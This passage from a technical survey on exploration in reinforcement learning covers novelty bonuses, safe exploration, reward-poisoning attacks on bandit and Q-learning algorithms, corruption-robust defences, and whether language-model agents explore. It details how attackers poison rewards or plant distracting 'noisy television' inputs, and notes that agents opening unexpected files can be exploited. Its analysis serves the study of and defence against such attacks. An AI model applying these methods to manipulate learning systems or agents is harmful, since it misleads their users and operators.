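The third agent has a count-based bonus, which adds η to the value of stepping into a cell the agent has never entered and nothing for cells it has visited. At the start, the new cell on the right scores η − 0.05 and the small reward scores 0.1, so the agent goes right if η is above 0.15. The same η is enough to get it through the rest of the corridor to the large reward. By then it has used up the bonuses, but it keeps going right because that is worth 0.63 and the small reward only 0.1. With η = 0.1, it behaves just like the greedy agent.

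The weight has to exceed the nearby reward plus the penalty for the first step. If the nearby reward were 0.5, the large reward would still be the better choice, but the agent would need a weight above 0.55 to discover it.

Morere and Ramos found a similar difference in a simulated taxi task. The agent earned a positive reward only for delivering a passenger, and received a small penalty for picking up or dropping off in the wrong place. An epsilon-greedy agent never reached the target score, while an agent with a bonus based on visit counts reached it nine times out of ten.

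### Mazes where aiming for the goal fails

Lehman and Stanley tested whether an agent can do better by ignoring its goal altogether. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of small neural networks, scores each one, and makes altered copies of the best. Each network steered a simulated robot through a maze for a fixed time, using sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. In one version, the score was higher the closer the robot finished to the goal. In the other, called novelty search, the score was

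$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

where x is the place where the robot finished and the $\mu_i$ are the k nearest places where other robots, current or past, had finished. A robot scored well by ending up somewhere new, whether or not it was near the goal. As a check, the researchers also ran the algorithm with random scores.

| Maze | Scored by nearness to goal | Scored by novelty | Random scores |
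|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

Both mazes had dead ends that led towards the goal. In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, while scoring by nearness to the goal needed 56,334. In the hard maze, a robot had to move well away from the goal before it could get there, and scoring by nearness did no better than scoring at random.

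Removing two walls from the maze made novelty search fail. Robots could then wander out into empty space, where every stopping place was new but gave no useful information about the maze. Novelty search had worked in the closed maze partly because the walls limited how much useless novelty robots could find. Scoring robots by their nearness to the goal also failed in the open maze, so abandoning novelty would not have solved the problem.

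Novelty search also depends on what counts as different. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its final distance from the goal, so that robots in opposite corners could look the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. In *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms*, Paolo (2022) had the algorithm learn its own description of behaviour from camera images. Paolo acknowledges that random changes in the images, such as those on a noisy television, could make familiar behaviour look new, and that the thesis's methods cannot deal with this.

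The problem with scoring by nearness to the goal may be that it reduces all progress to one number. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) splits the objective into parts, such as the reward collected in each quarter of the maze, and selects on each part separately. With 16 or 64 parts, this did better than MAP-Elites, an algorithm designed to keep a diverse collection of solutions.

### Promising places the agent cannot get back to

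An agent may find the right direction and still fail to pursue it. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest two ways this happens to agents with exploration bonuses, which they call detachment and derailment.

Detachment happens when an agent loses track of a promising area before fully exploring it. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes and a novelty bonus draws it halfway through the western one. By chance it then wanders into the eastern maze, finds plenty of bonus, and explores it to the end. Meanwhile, its neural network overwrites what it learned about the western maze. The agent has already used up the bonus on the path to the unexplored half, so nothing leads it back there.

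Detachment suggests that a planted distraction could do lasting harm even if its novelty runs out, although Ecoffet and colleagues were not concerned with planted distractions. An agent could fail its task if it stays in a novel side room long enough to forget a route it had half explored.

Derailment occurs when the agent's own exploration keeps it from returning to a place. If the route takes 100 exact steps and each has a 5% chance of going wrong because of a random action, the agent arrives with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about once in 170 attempts. With fewer random actions it would arrive more often but would hardly explore once it got there. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues note in *First return, then explore* (2020) that starting with many random actions and reducing them over time has the same drawback, because the agent has almost stopped exploring by the time it can reliably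 reach a distant place. They make the same point about an entropy bonus, which encourages a policy to keep its choices random. The bonus applies equally along the whole route, so it can easily be too high for the journey or too low for the destination.

The Go-Explore algorithm keeps an archive of the places it has reached and the best route it has found to each. It picks a place from the archive, returns there without exploring on the way, and only then takes random actions, adding any new places to the archive. For Atari games, it shrinks each screen image to a coarse greyscale picture and treats identical pictures as the same place. Afterwards, the best routes serve as demonstrations for training a policy that can cope with random disturbances.

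Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier algorithm tested under the same conditions. It averaged 6,954 in Pitfall, where earlier algorithms had scored no points and the average human player scores 6,463.

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves. An agent with a count-based bonus, using the same description of places and 50 times as many frames, never found the reward. It discovered how to grasp the object in all 20 runs, but in 18 of them it grasped the object at most a tenth as often as it touched it. Grasping was among the rarest things it did and so earned some of the highest bonuses. The researchers therefore attribute the failure to derailment rather than a lack of incentive.

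These results relied on a simulator that could jump straight back to a saved state. A later version that had to return through its own actions also beat earlier algorithms in both games, though the researchers gave it extra information, such as the character's position. Neither version has any obvious protection against a noisy television. If each picture on the screen looked different enough to count as a new place, the archive would fill with worthless entries.

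### Places an agent cannot leave

In most of these games, an agent that makes a bad move loses the episode and starts again. A physical robot that drives into a crater may not get a second attempt. Much of the theory of exploration excludes this problem by assuming ergodicity, meaning that an agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy.

Without that assumption, optimism about the unknown is dangerous. Suppose the corridor has a pit next to the starting cell, and the agent uses the same weight that got it out of the deceptive state, η = 0.2. Because the agent has never entered the pit, the pit scores 0.2 against 0.1 for the small reward, so the agent steps in and is destroyed.

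Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, tested an agent in a grid where it could drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. The agent used an adapted version of R-max, an algorithm that gives poorly known moves a large bonus. It dropped into low ground and got stuck before it had seen the whole map.

Their solution is to let the agent explore only where it can probably get back. Let $\pi_o$ be the policy for going out, $\pi_r$ a policy for returning, and $s_0$ the home state. The outward policy is safe at level δ if there is a return policy such that

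$$\Pr\left(\text{agent gets back to } s_0 \mid \pi_o \text{ until recall, then } \pi_r\right) \ge \delta$$

The recall can come at any moment, and the probability accounts for the agent's uncertainty about the map. A single return policy has to work across the maps the agent considers possible. If the way home is either up or to the left and the agent cannot tell which, the trip is not safe even though one of them works. Among the policies that pass this test, the agent chooses the one with the largest exploration bonus.

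Moldovan and Abbeel tried this on a simulated rover, using real height data from a 2 km by 1 km patch of Mars. They measured how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of getting back | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Some safety requirement therefore helps exploration, but a stricter one can limit it. The rover learned over four times as much when it accepted a 30% risk of not returning as when it accepted 2%.

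The method gives up some good exploration to get its guarantee. Deciding exactly whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in general), so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter test that also rules out some safe routes. In one grid, the test overestimated the risk by a factor of two. An agent that required certainty that it could get back did not enter an area where the bonuses were much higher. If the best reward lies beyond a drop, such an agent will settle for a worse one, so a deceptive state can hold it more easily. The guarantee also depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs about the map are.

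*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) uses a similar condition, limiting the agent to points it can both reach and return from. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how an agent could instead call a person to bring it back from a state it cannot leave, though this takes that person's time.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that better learning alone will not remove the danger. They consider agents guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such an agent must keep trying everything. If no course of action gives nearly the maximum reward forever, then with probability 1 the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it never again gets a recognisable opportunity to destroy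 itself. An agent that has ruined its prospects still meets the standard, because the best policy from that point would do no better.

The theorem concerns infinite time, so a designer can't use it to predict how soon the damage will come. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and stops needing help, but it is no longer guaranteed to find anything better than what the mentor can do.

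### Why one exploration weight cannot avoid both traps

If a screen that shows a new picture at every look replaces the pit, and the agent counts each picture as a new cell, then watching forever is worth η/(1 − 0.95) = 20η. Even an agent that already knows the way to the large reward will prefer the screen if 20η is more than 0.63, meaning η is above about 0.03. But the agent needed a weight above 0.15 to discover the large reward, so no weight lets it both find the reward and resist the screen. An agent that planned ahead for the bonuses in all five new cells would need a weight of only about 0.06 to cross the corridor, but that is still too high to resist the screen.

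In general, with r for the nearby reward, c for the cost of the first step towards the larger one, and V for the value of the better route, a safe weight has to satisfy

$$r + c < \eta < (1-\gamma)\,V$$

Such a weight exists if the distant reward is large enough. If the reward were 10 instead of 1, V would be about 8, and any weight between 0.15 and 0.4 would work. Even then, the agent would have to find the reward before it found the screen.

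A designer usually has to choose the weight without knowing r, c or V. Anyone who can add a nearby reward or a changing screen can narrow the range further. Even knowing the scale of the rewards may not be enough to choose a good weight. When Morere and Ramos multiplied the task rewards in a simple gridworld by 100 and raised the exploration weight to match, an agent that added the bonus to its reward still did worse than before.

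The conflict also requires a bonus that lasts as long as the agent watches the screen. If the bonus fades for random noise, as it does when it is based on disagreement between models, the screen no longer limits how large the weight can be. An endless supply of learnable but useless rooms could restore that limit, and pits remain dangerous with any bonus for unfamiliar states.

Changing the weight during learning helps with only part of the problem. Morere and Ramos keep separate estimates of future task reward and future exploration bonus, so a designer can switch exploration off at any time. In the taxi task, they switched it off once the agent reached a target score. The agent then averaged 0.08, compared with −33.26 for an agent whose learned values still contained old bonuses. A designer could therefore start with a large weight to get past deceptive states and set it to zero later.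 But an agent that finds the screen during the first phase may never reach the target score that would end that phase. If the phase had a fixed time limit instead, the agent would eventually leave the screen but go straight to the small reward, because it had never explored the corridor.

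## Attacks on bandit and reinforcement-learning algorithms

A noisy television doesn't change the task reward, but attackers who can change it have another way to exploit exploration, which can take very little tampering. A good learning algorithm soon stops trying options that look bad. If an attacker lowers the reward for the best option on the few occasions the algorithm tries it, the algorithm can settle on a worse option almost permanently.

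### An attacker between the world and the learner

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, place an attacker between a bandit algorithm and the world that rewards it. In round t the algorithm pulls an arm and the world produces a reward $r_t^0$. The attacker sees both, chooses an amount $\alpha_t$ to take off, and the algorithm receives

$$r_t = r_t^0 - \alpha_t$$

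The attacker wants the algorithm to pull a chosen target arm, which is not the best one, in all but a vanishing fraction of the T rounds. The total size of the attack is the sum of the absolute values of the changes, $\sum_t |\alpha_t|$. Neither the attacker nor the algorithm knows the arms' true averages.

Jun and colleagues consider large recommendation systems in which one program chooses the arm, another matches the choice with its reward, and a third updates the algorithm. Someone with access to the records passed between these programs could steer readers of a news site towards certain articles, or most patients in an adaptive clinical trial towards a worse treatment.

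An attacker who knew the arms' average rewards could subtract the difference plus a little more whenever the algorithm pulled an arm better than the target. The target would then be the best arm according to the rewards the algorithm receives, and a better algorithm would settle on it sooner. An algorithm with logarithmic regret pulls the other arms only about log T times over T rounds, so the total amount subtracted is also about log T.

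An attacker who doesn't know the arms' average rewards could guess a constant to subtract from the best arm's reward each time the algorithm pulls it. If that arm's average is 1 higher than the target arm's, subtracting 1.2 works, but subtracting 0.8 leaves it 0.2 ahead and the attack fails. Jun and colleagues show how to carry out the attack without guessing the constant.

### The cost of attacking epsilon-greedy

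Take the two arms from the first bandit example, where A gives a reward on 50% of pulls and B on 60%. The attacker wants the algorithm to pull A. The algorithm tries each arm once and then, in round t, picks an arm at random with probability 2/t. Half of these random picks are B, so as long as B looks worse than A, B's chance of being picked in round t is 1/t. Over 10,000 rounds the expected number of trials of B is

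$$1 + \sum_{t=3}^{10{,}000}\frac{1}{t} \approx 1 + 8.3 = 9.3$$

So the attacker has to lower only about nine rewards. Taking 0.2 off each makes B look like an arm that averages 0.4, for a total reduction of about 1.9. Over a million rounds, the algorithm tries B about 14 times and the total reduction rises to only 2.8. The total grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds because the sum of 1/t does.

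With so few trials, B could still look better than A by luck. Jun and colleagues' attack therefore works from the running averages and leaves a safety margin. After every pull of B, it makes sure that

$$\hat\mu_B \le \hat\mu_A - 2\beta(N_A), \qquad \beta(N) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N}\ln\frac{\pi^2 K N^2}{3\delta}}$$

Here $N_A$ is the number of times the algorithm has pulled A, K is the number of arms, σ measures how noisy the rewards are, and δ sets the chance of failure. Suppose A has averaged 0.5 over about 5,000 pulls, so the margin is about 0.1, and B's altered rewards have averaged 0.4 over eight pulls. If B's ninth pull gives a reward of 1, the attacker subtracts 0.6 to keep B's average at 0.4. If it gives 0, the attacker does nothing. The margin allows for A's average drifting down later.

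Jun and colleagues prove that with high probability this forces the algorithm to pull the target in every round in which it isn't picking at random. If the chance of a random pick falls in proportion to 1/t, the total cost is at most of order

$$\left(\sum_i \Delta_i\right)\log T + \sigma K\sqrt{\log T}$$

ignoring log log factors, where $\Delta_i$ is the amount by which arm i's average exceeds the target's.

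In their simulation, the two arms differed by 0.1 in mean reward, and the algorithm picked an arm at random with probability 1/t in round t. Over 10,000 rounds, it pulled the worse arm 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without. With that much exploration, the arm that looks worse should get about five pulls, so the attack in effect made the algorithm treat the better arm as the worse one.

### Why UCB is cheaper to attack

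The upper confidence bound rule goes back to an arm when its confidence radius makes up for its low average. In the version that Jun and colleagues attack, the radius is $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln t/N_i}$, where $N_i$ counts the pulls of arm i. The attacker leaves the first pull of every arm alone. After any later pull of a non-target arm, the attacker pushes that arm's average below the target's by the safety margin plus a handicap $\Delta_0$. The algorithm can return to the arm only when the radius is larger than the handicap:

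$$3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_i}} > \Delta_0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N_i < \frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\ln t$$

The theorem adds two pulls to this limit for each non-target arm. With a handicap equal to σ, the limit is about 147 pulls in ten million rounds. In simulations of the same length, UCB pulled the worse of two arms in all but two rounds under attack, compared with 156 times without an attack. Most of the total change to the rewards came at the beginning, when a few large changes made the good arm look so bad that the algorithm avoided it for a very long time.

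A larger handicap changes the reward more on each pull but leads to fewer pulls. An attacker who knows T in advance can balance the two and reduce the total change to about $K\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, achieves the same rate without knowing T, plus a fixed amount for the gaps between arms. The attack raises the handicap by 10% each time the algorithm returns to an arm, so the algorithm pulls that arm only about log log T times by round T.

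Zuo also proves that no attack can do much better. For two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ, a successful attack on UCB must change the rewards by a total of at least a constant times $\Delta + \sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, whereas one on epsilon-greedy must change them by at least a constant times $\Delta\log T$. Large losses can keep UCB from returning to an arm, but epsilon-greedy's random picks ignore the rewards, so the attacker has to alter the reward after each one. Zuo therefore suggests that UCB may be the easiest bandit algorithm to exploit. Its reward-guided exploration helps it learn efficiently but also makes it easier to attack than an algorithm that explores at random.

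Adding some randomness does not remove this weakness. Thompson sampling draws a random plausible value for each arm's average and picks the arm with the highest draw, so it is very unlikely to pick an arm with a terrible record. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2024), a later version of the work, gives matching lower bounds for UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy. Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling has the same $\sqrt{\log T}$ rate as the one on UCB.

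### Spoiling good options or promoting a bad one

All these attacks make the good arms look worse. The attacker could instead make the target look better, but Jun and colleagues point out that the total change to the rewards would then grow linearly with T. In the example above, the attacker would have to add 0.2 to the reward on about 9,990 pulls of A, a total change of nearly 2,000, compared with 1.9 for making B look worse. If the attack succeeds, the algorithm pulls A almost all the time, and each unaltered reward would move A's average back towards its true value.

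An attacker may be able to make an option look bad without access to the system's records. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes a form of click fraud in which a bot repeatedly makes searches that bring up a competitor's advertisement and never clicks on it. This lowers the advertisement's estimated click rate, so the system shows another one.

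Real manipulators often promote their own product rather than suppress competitors. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) mention Amazon sellers who recruit reviewers through private Facebook groups and refund their purchases in return for five-star reviews. They study an attacker who can only add fake records to the history that a bandit algorithm starts from, and every fake reward must be within the valid range. They identify conditions under which the attacker must use promotion to keep the number of fake records small.

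Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the target arm truly pays close to 0. Fake zeros can make the other arm look equally bad but no worse, and UCB will go back to that arm unless its confidence radius is small. The attacker can shrink the radius by adding more fake zeros, or add fake top ratings to the target. If fake praise must still be lifting the target's average by ρ after T rounds of honest feedback, it takes about Tρ top ratings. The other arm's radius must be below ρ too, so the total is roughly

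$$T\rho + \frac{9\sigma^2\ln T}{\rho^2}$$

The total number of fake records is smallest when ρ makes the first term twice the second. For a million rounds and σ = 0.5, the attacker then needs about 40,000 fake high rewards for the target and 20,000 fake low rewards for the other arm. If the target truly averaged 0.5, the attacker would need no fake rewards for it and only about 125 fake zeros for the other arm. Zeng and colleagues prove that the number of fake records generally ranges from about K log T for a target with a decent average reward to about $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$ for one near the bottom of the scale. A small attack therefore needs either a reasonably good target or the power to give rewards below the normal minimum, which Jun and colleagues allow.

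The fake zeros lower an arm's average and also inflate the number of times UCB seems to have tried it, which an outsider normally can't do. The higher count directly reduces the arm's exploration bonus.

An attacker who alters rewards has to change them more to make a useless option attractive than to make a good one unattractive. A noisy television makes a useless option attractive on every look, and the agent computes the novelty bonus itself from what it observes. The coin-flip screen from the earlier example adds an unweighted bonus of 2,500 over 10,000 looks, and the attacker only has to supply the screen, without seeing the agent's actions or touching its reward. However, a screen works only on an agent that has a suitable bonus and only in places where the attacker can put one, whereas an attacker who controls the rewards can make even epsilon-greedy, which has no exploration drive,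 choose any arm.

### Poisoning agents that move around

In reinforcement learning, an attacker may want to change what the agent does in a particular state. The agent has to reach that state before the attacker can teach it anything there.

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma et al., 2020) studies attacks on Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for every action in every state. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry for the action it took towards the sum of the reward it received and the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The attacker knows the whole environment, sees the table, and can raise or lower each reward by at most L.

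If L is small enough, the attack cannot work. Changing every reward by L changes any learned value by at most L/(1 − γ). At worst, the attacker raises a bad action and lowers the best one by that amount, so the agent still learns the right policy if

$$L < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{2}$$

where g is the smallest gap in value between the best and second-best action in any state. In Zhang and colleagues' main example, an agent moves along a chain of five states, losing 0.1 per move and gaining 1 at the far end. The attacker wants it to turn back at the start and walk into the wall. With γ = 0.9 and a smallest gap of about 0.14, an attacker limited to less than 0.0069 per step must fail. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions, though a designer can't always choose how close two real options are.

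For larger limits, they compare two kinds of attack. In a fixed attack, the change to the reward depends only on the state and action, while in an adaptive attack it also depends on what the agent has learned so far. The fixed attack needed about 9,430 steps to force the policy on the agent in the five-state chain, and a hand-designed adaptive one needed about 30. The adaptive attack had a limit of 1 and the fixed one a limit of 0.2, so adapting accounts for only part of this difference. When the limit was only 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones. But when both had a limit of 2, the time the best fixed attack needed grew exponentially with the length of the chain, while the time for adaptive attacks grew only linearly.

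This is because epsilon-greedy exploration covers an environment slowly, as in the corridor where random steps almost never reached the far end. A fixed attack has to wait until the agent happens to visit the targeted states. An adaptive attack can first alter rewards to lead the agent to a targeted state, then teach it the bad action there. Poor exploration therefore makes an agent harder to attack for someone who can't watch it learn, but offers little protection against someone who can. The fast attack also depends on targeting only a few states.

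Some agents learn from rewards without changing their weights, by reading a record of their recent actions and results. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) considers attackers who corrupt a fraction of the rewards such an agent sees after training, so fixed weights alone don't rule out reward poisoning.

### Does exploring less make an agent safer?

*Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2021) tested a much cruder attacker on agents with different exploration rates. Each agent learned to reach one of three goals, with rewards of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, in a 20-by-20 grid. After 1,000 episodes, the attacker began flipping the sign of the reward with a fixed probability whenever the agent reached a goal.

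When the attacker flipped 30% of the rewards, agents with low exploration rates did badly at first and then partly recovered. Agents with high rates suffered more, and a purely greedy agent lost its policy altogether. When the attacker flipped more than 40%, every agent failed. Majadas and colleagues conclude that agents with low exploration rates are more resilient because they reach the goal more often and so still collect more positive rewards than negative ones.

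It may seem odd that 40% is enough, since honest rewards would still be in the majority. The agent's learning rate was 0.125, so each new reward moved the value of the final step an eighth of the way towards itself. If that value starts at 1 and the attacker flips every reward, then after n visits it is

$$2\times 0.875^{\,n} - 1$$

which is negative from the sixth visit on. The agent then prefers to stay away from the goal, and a greedy agent never goes back to find out that most rewards there are honest. This also helps to explain why Majadas and colleagues found flipping every reward to be the cheapest attack, needing fewer than 400 flips against any agent.

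Their conclusion seems to contradict the results on bandits, where an attacker must change rewards more when epsilon-greedy explores more. If the algorithm in the two-armed example picked at random in 10% of rounds forever, it would try B about 500 times in 10,000 rounds. The attacker would have to change rewards by a total of about 100 instead of 1.9, and that total would grow linearly with the number of rounds.

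Much of the difference comes from the effect of random actions. In a two-armed bandit, a random pick chooses the better arm half the time. In the grid, the goals were 20 to 25 steps from the start, so random steps mostly kept the agent from reaching them. The agents with the highest exploration rates behaved almost randomly even without an attack, so their failure under attack is weak evidence about security.

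The attackers also differ. Jun and colleagues' attacker sees every reward and subtracts just enough to mislead the algorithm, so more exploration forces the attacker to change the rewards more in total but doesn't help the algorithm learn their true values. The attacker in the grid flips rewards at random and leaves many unchanged, so an agent that keeps returning to the goal benefits from the unchanged ones. Neither result supports a general rule that exploring less is safer. Majadas and colleagues got their most robust agent by starting with fully random exploration and reducing it to zero over 5,000 episodes. That agent did nearly as well as an unattacked one when the attacker flipped fewer than 30% of rewards, even if the attack began in the first episode.

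### Algorithms that tolerate corruption

A bandit algorithm can resist attacks by not relying on a small number of early trials. Lykouris and colleagues start from active arm elimination, an algorithm closely related to UCB. It pulls the arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once that arm's confidence interval lies entirely below another's. An attacker who corrupts the first few trials can make the algorithm drop the best arm.

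Their attacker is weaker than Jun and colleagues' in one respect. In each round, the algorithm first sets the probability of picking each arm. The attacker, who knows these probabilities, then changes the rewards of any arms, and only afterwards does the algorithm draw one. The total corruption is the largest change to any arm in each round, added up over all rounds:

$$C = \sum_t \max_a \left|r_t(a) - r_t^0(a)\right|$$

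This makes randomness in the algorithm's choices a useful defense. To spoil B every time an epsilon-greedy algorithm might try it, the attacker would have to change B's reward in all 10,000 rounds, so the attack that totaled 1.9 would now count as 2,000 units of corruption. Attacking only the opening rounds would require less corruption. Randomness in the environment doesn't protect UCB, because anyone who knows its past rewards can work out which arm it will pull next.

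If the designer knows C, the simplest remedy is to add C/n to an arm's confidence radius after n pulls. The attacker can then get the best arm dropped only with small probability. But the algorithm takes longer to drop bad arms, even when there is no attack.

Lykouris and colleagues avoid most of this loss by running two copies of the algorithm. For C = 100, a slow copy plays in one round out of a hundred, chosen at random, and a fast copy plays in the others. The attacker cannot tell in advance which copy will play, so on average only about one unit of corruption reaches the slow copy. The fast copy must drop any arm that the slow copy drops. If the attacker has caused the fast copy to drop the best arm, the slow copy eventually corrects the mistake by dropping the others.

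A designer usually doesn't know C, so the full algorithm runs about log T copies, called layers, and picks layer ℓ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. With 100 units of corruption, the seventh layer plays about once in 128 rounds and sees less than one unit on average. Its decisions bind all the faster layers. The regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

$$\sum_{a\neq a^*}\frac{KC\log(KT/\delta)+\log T}{\Delta_a}\,\log(KT/\delta)$$

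where $a^*$ is the best arm and $\Delta_a$ is the gap between it and arm a. The corruption has such a large effect because the reliable layer plays so seldom. While it gathers evidence, the faster layers may keep pulling the wrong arm.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose one of two arms is better by 1, and the attacker makes them look identical for the first C rounds. Any algorithm can only guess between them during those rounds, so it loses C/2 of the true reward on average. Lykouris and colleagues also prove a lower bound for algorithms that have logarithmic regret when nobody attacks. Such an algorithm tries the worse arm so rarely that it must go through a long stretch with only a constant number of such tries. If the attacker makes the best arm look worse before that stretch begins, the algorithm will hardly test it until the stretch ends. The attacker can choose C so that, with constant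 probability, the regret is at least proportional to C.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, improve the bound with an algorithm that never permanently drops an arm. It works in epochs, each typically about four times as long as the last. If an arm seemed worse than the best by a gap of $\hat\Delta$ in the previous epoch, the algorithm pulls it about $c/\hat\Delta^2$ times, where $c$ is a constant. An arm that seemed 0.5 worse gets about $4c$ pulls, and one that seemed 0.1 worse gets about $100c$. Because each epoch uses only data from the one before, the attacker has to keep corrupting rewards to make a good arm look bad, and this takes much more corruption in the later, longer epochs.

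The algorithm, called BARBAR, has regret at most of order KC plus roughly the regret it would have without corruption. With four arms and a million rounds, even the best algorithms can have regret of around $\sqrt{KT}$ = 2,000 when the arms are hard to tell apart. KC would reach the same size at about 500 units of corruption, ignoring constants and logarithms. The table compares the bounds for two arms with a gap of Δ, leaving out constants and the dependence on δ.

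| Algorithm | Regret bound without an attack | Regret bound with corruption C |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | log T / Δ | can be proportional to T |
| Elimination with wider intervals, C known | (log T + C) / Δ | (log T + C) / Δ |
| Fast and slow copies, C known | log T / Δ | C (log T)² / Δ |
| Many layers, C unknown | (log T)² / Δ | C (log T)² / Δ |
| BARBAR, C unknown | log T · log log T / Δ | C + log T · log log T / Δ |

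### The price when nobody attacks

The layered algorithm's protection increases its regret bound by a factor of log T, about 14 for a million rounds, even if no attack occurs. BARBAR's extra factor grows much more slowly, so in theory its protection adds very little regret.

BARBAR's constants are large, however. It starts by pulling every arm $1024\ln\left(\frac{8K}{\delta}\log_2 T\right)$ times. With four arms, a million rounds and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 9,700 pulls each, so nearly 39,000 rounds pass before the algorithm favours any arm. The constants come from Gupta and colleagues' proof. Smaller ones might work well in practice, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

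Later work has extended these results to linear bandits. In a linear bandit, d numbers describe each arm, and the arm's average reward is a weighted sum of them with the same weights for every arm, so pulling one arm also gives information about others. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) describes how bounds that multiply the regret by the corruption C were replaced by bounds that add the two, as BARBAR's does. When the available arms change from round to round, the best possible regret over T rounds is about $d\sqrt{T} + dC$.

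Even a problem that needs no exploration has a price. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) constructs one with two actions whose average rewards are exact opposites, so trying either action reveals the value of both. Without corruption, an agent never has to try the action it thinks is worse. Yet if the gap is Δ, C is at least 1/Δ and T is at least 1/Δ², the attacker can cause regret of at least

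$$\frac{1}{16}\min\left\{\sqrt{T},\ \sqrt{C/\Delta}\right\}$$

This is only about 6 for Δ = 0.01, C = 100 and 10,000 rounds, but it shows that corrupted rewards can do harm even when the agent has nothing to gain from exploring.

It is harder to defend against an attacker who sees the chosen action before changing the reward, as in Jun and colleagues' model. Many algorithms designed for rewards that vary over time divide each observed reward by the probability of choosing that action, to compensate for trying some actions rarely. If the algorithm picks an action 1% of the time and the attacker changes its reward by 0.1 in one of those rounds, the estimate for that round changes by 10. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) gives an algorithm that limits this effect. With K actions, its regret is at most about $\sqrt{dT\log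 K} + dC$, where the first term matches the best known rate without corruption and the second is unavoidable.

The first term grows like the square root of T, much faster than the log T that UCB achieves when rewards are random and uncorrupted. The algorithm also needs the attacker's budget C as an input. If the designer sets a budget close to T, the bound becomes useless, because no algorithm can lose much more than T in T rounds. A smaller budget gives a useful guarantee, but only against attackers who stay within it.

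An attacker can always exceed such a budget while keeping the total change to the rewards from growing in proportion to T. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) considers algorithms whose average regret per round shrinks to zero even when an adversary chooses the rewards. It proves that an attacker can make any of them choose a target arm in nearly every round, with a total change to the rewards that becomes negligible compared with T. As with UCB, once the attacker has made the target look best, an algorithm that learns well will seldom try other arms, and the attacker alters rewards only when it does.

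## Whether language-model agents have an exploration drive

The attacks described so far target explicitly programmed exploration rules. Nobody wrote such a rule for language-model agents, so researchers have to infer from an agent's behaviour whether it favours actions because they are unfamiliar or informative. Most evidence suggests this tendency is weak. Agents often ignore useful things they come across and settle early on whatever looks good. But they open unexpected files often enough for an attacker to exploit.

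### The case that agents sample without curiosity

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language-model agents explore at random rather than out of curiosity. The model's weights stay fixed during a task, so the agent's actions vary only because the context grows and because software picks tokens partly at random. A developer can raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, or generate several answers and keep the best. These methods change how the software samples from the model, not the model itself. Amayuelas and colleagues call this interaction-level exploration and contrast it with model-level adaptation, in which some part of the agent gets better at predicting its environment.

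From the older research on curiosity in reinforcement learning, they derive five requirements:

1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, as opposed to what it will itself write next.
2. Those predictions improve during the task because of what the agent observes.
3. The agent chooses actions because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement outlasts the context in which it arose.
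5. The agent decides for itself what to investigate.

An agent has to meet the first four to count as curious. The fifth applies only to open-ended work, where nobody has given the agent a question.

An agent that explores stochastically to find out why a software test fails thinks of several fixes, tries them in no particular order, and adds each failure to its context. A curious agent might suspect either a wrong setting or a bug in the date-handling code. It would predict the test's result in another time zone under each explanation, run the test there because the result would distinguish between them, and save what it learned.

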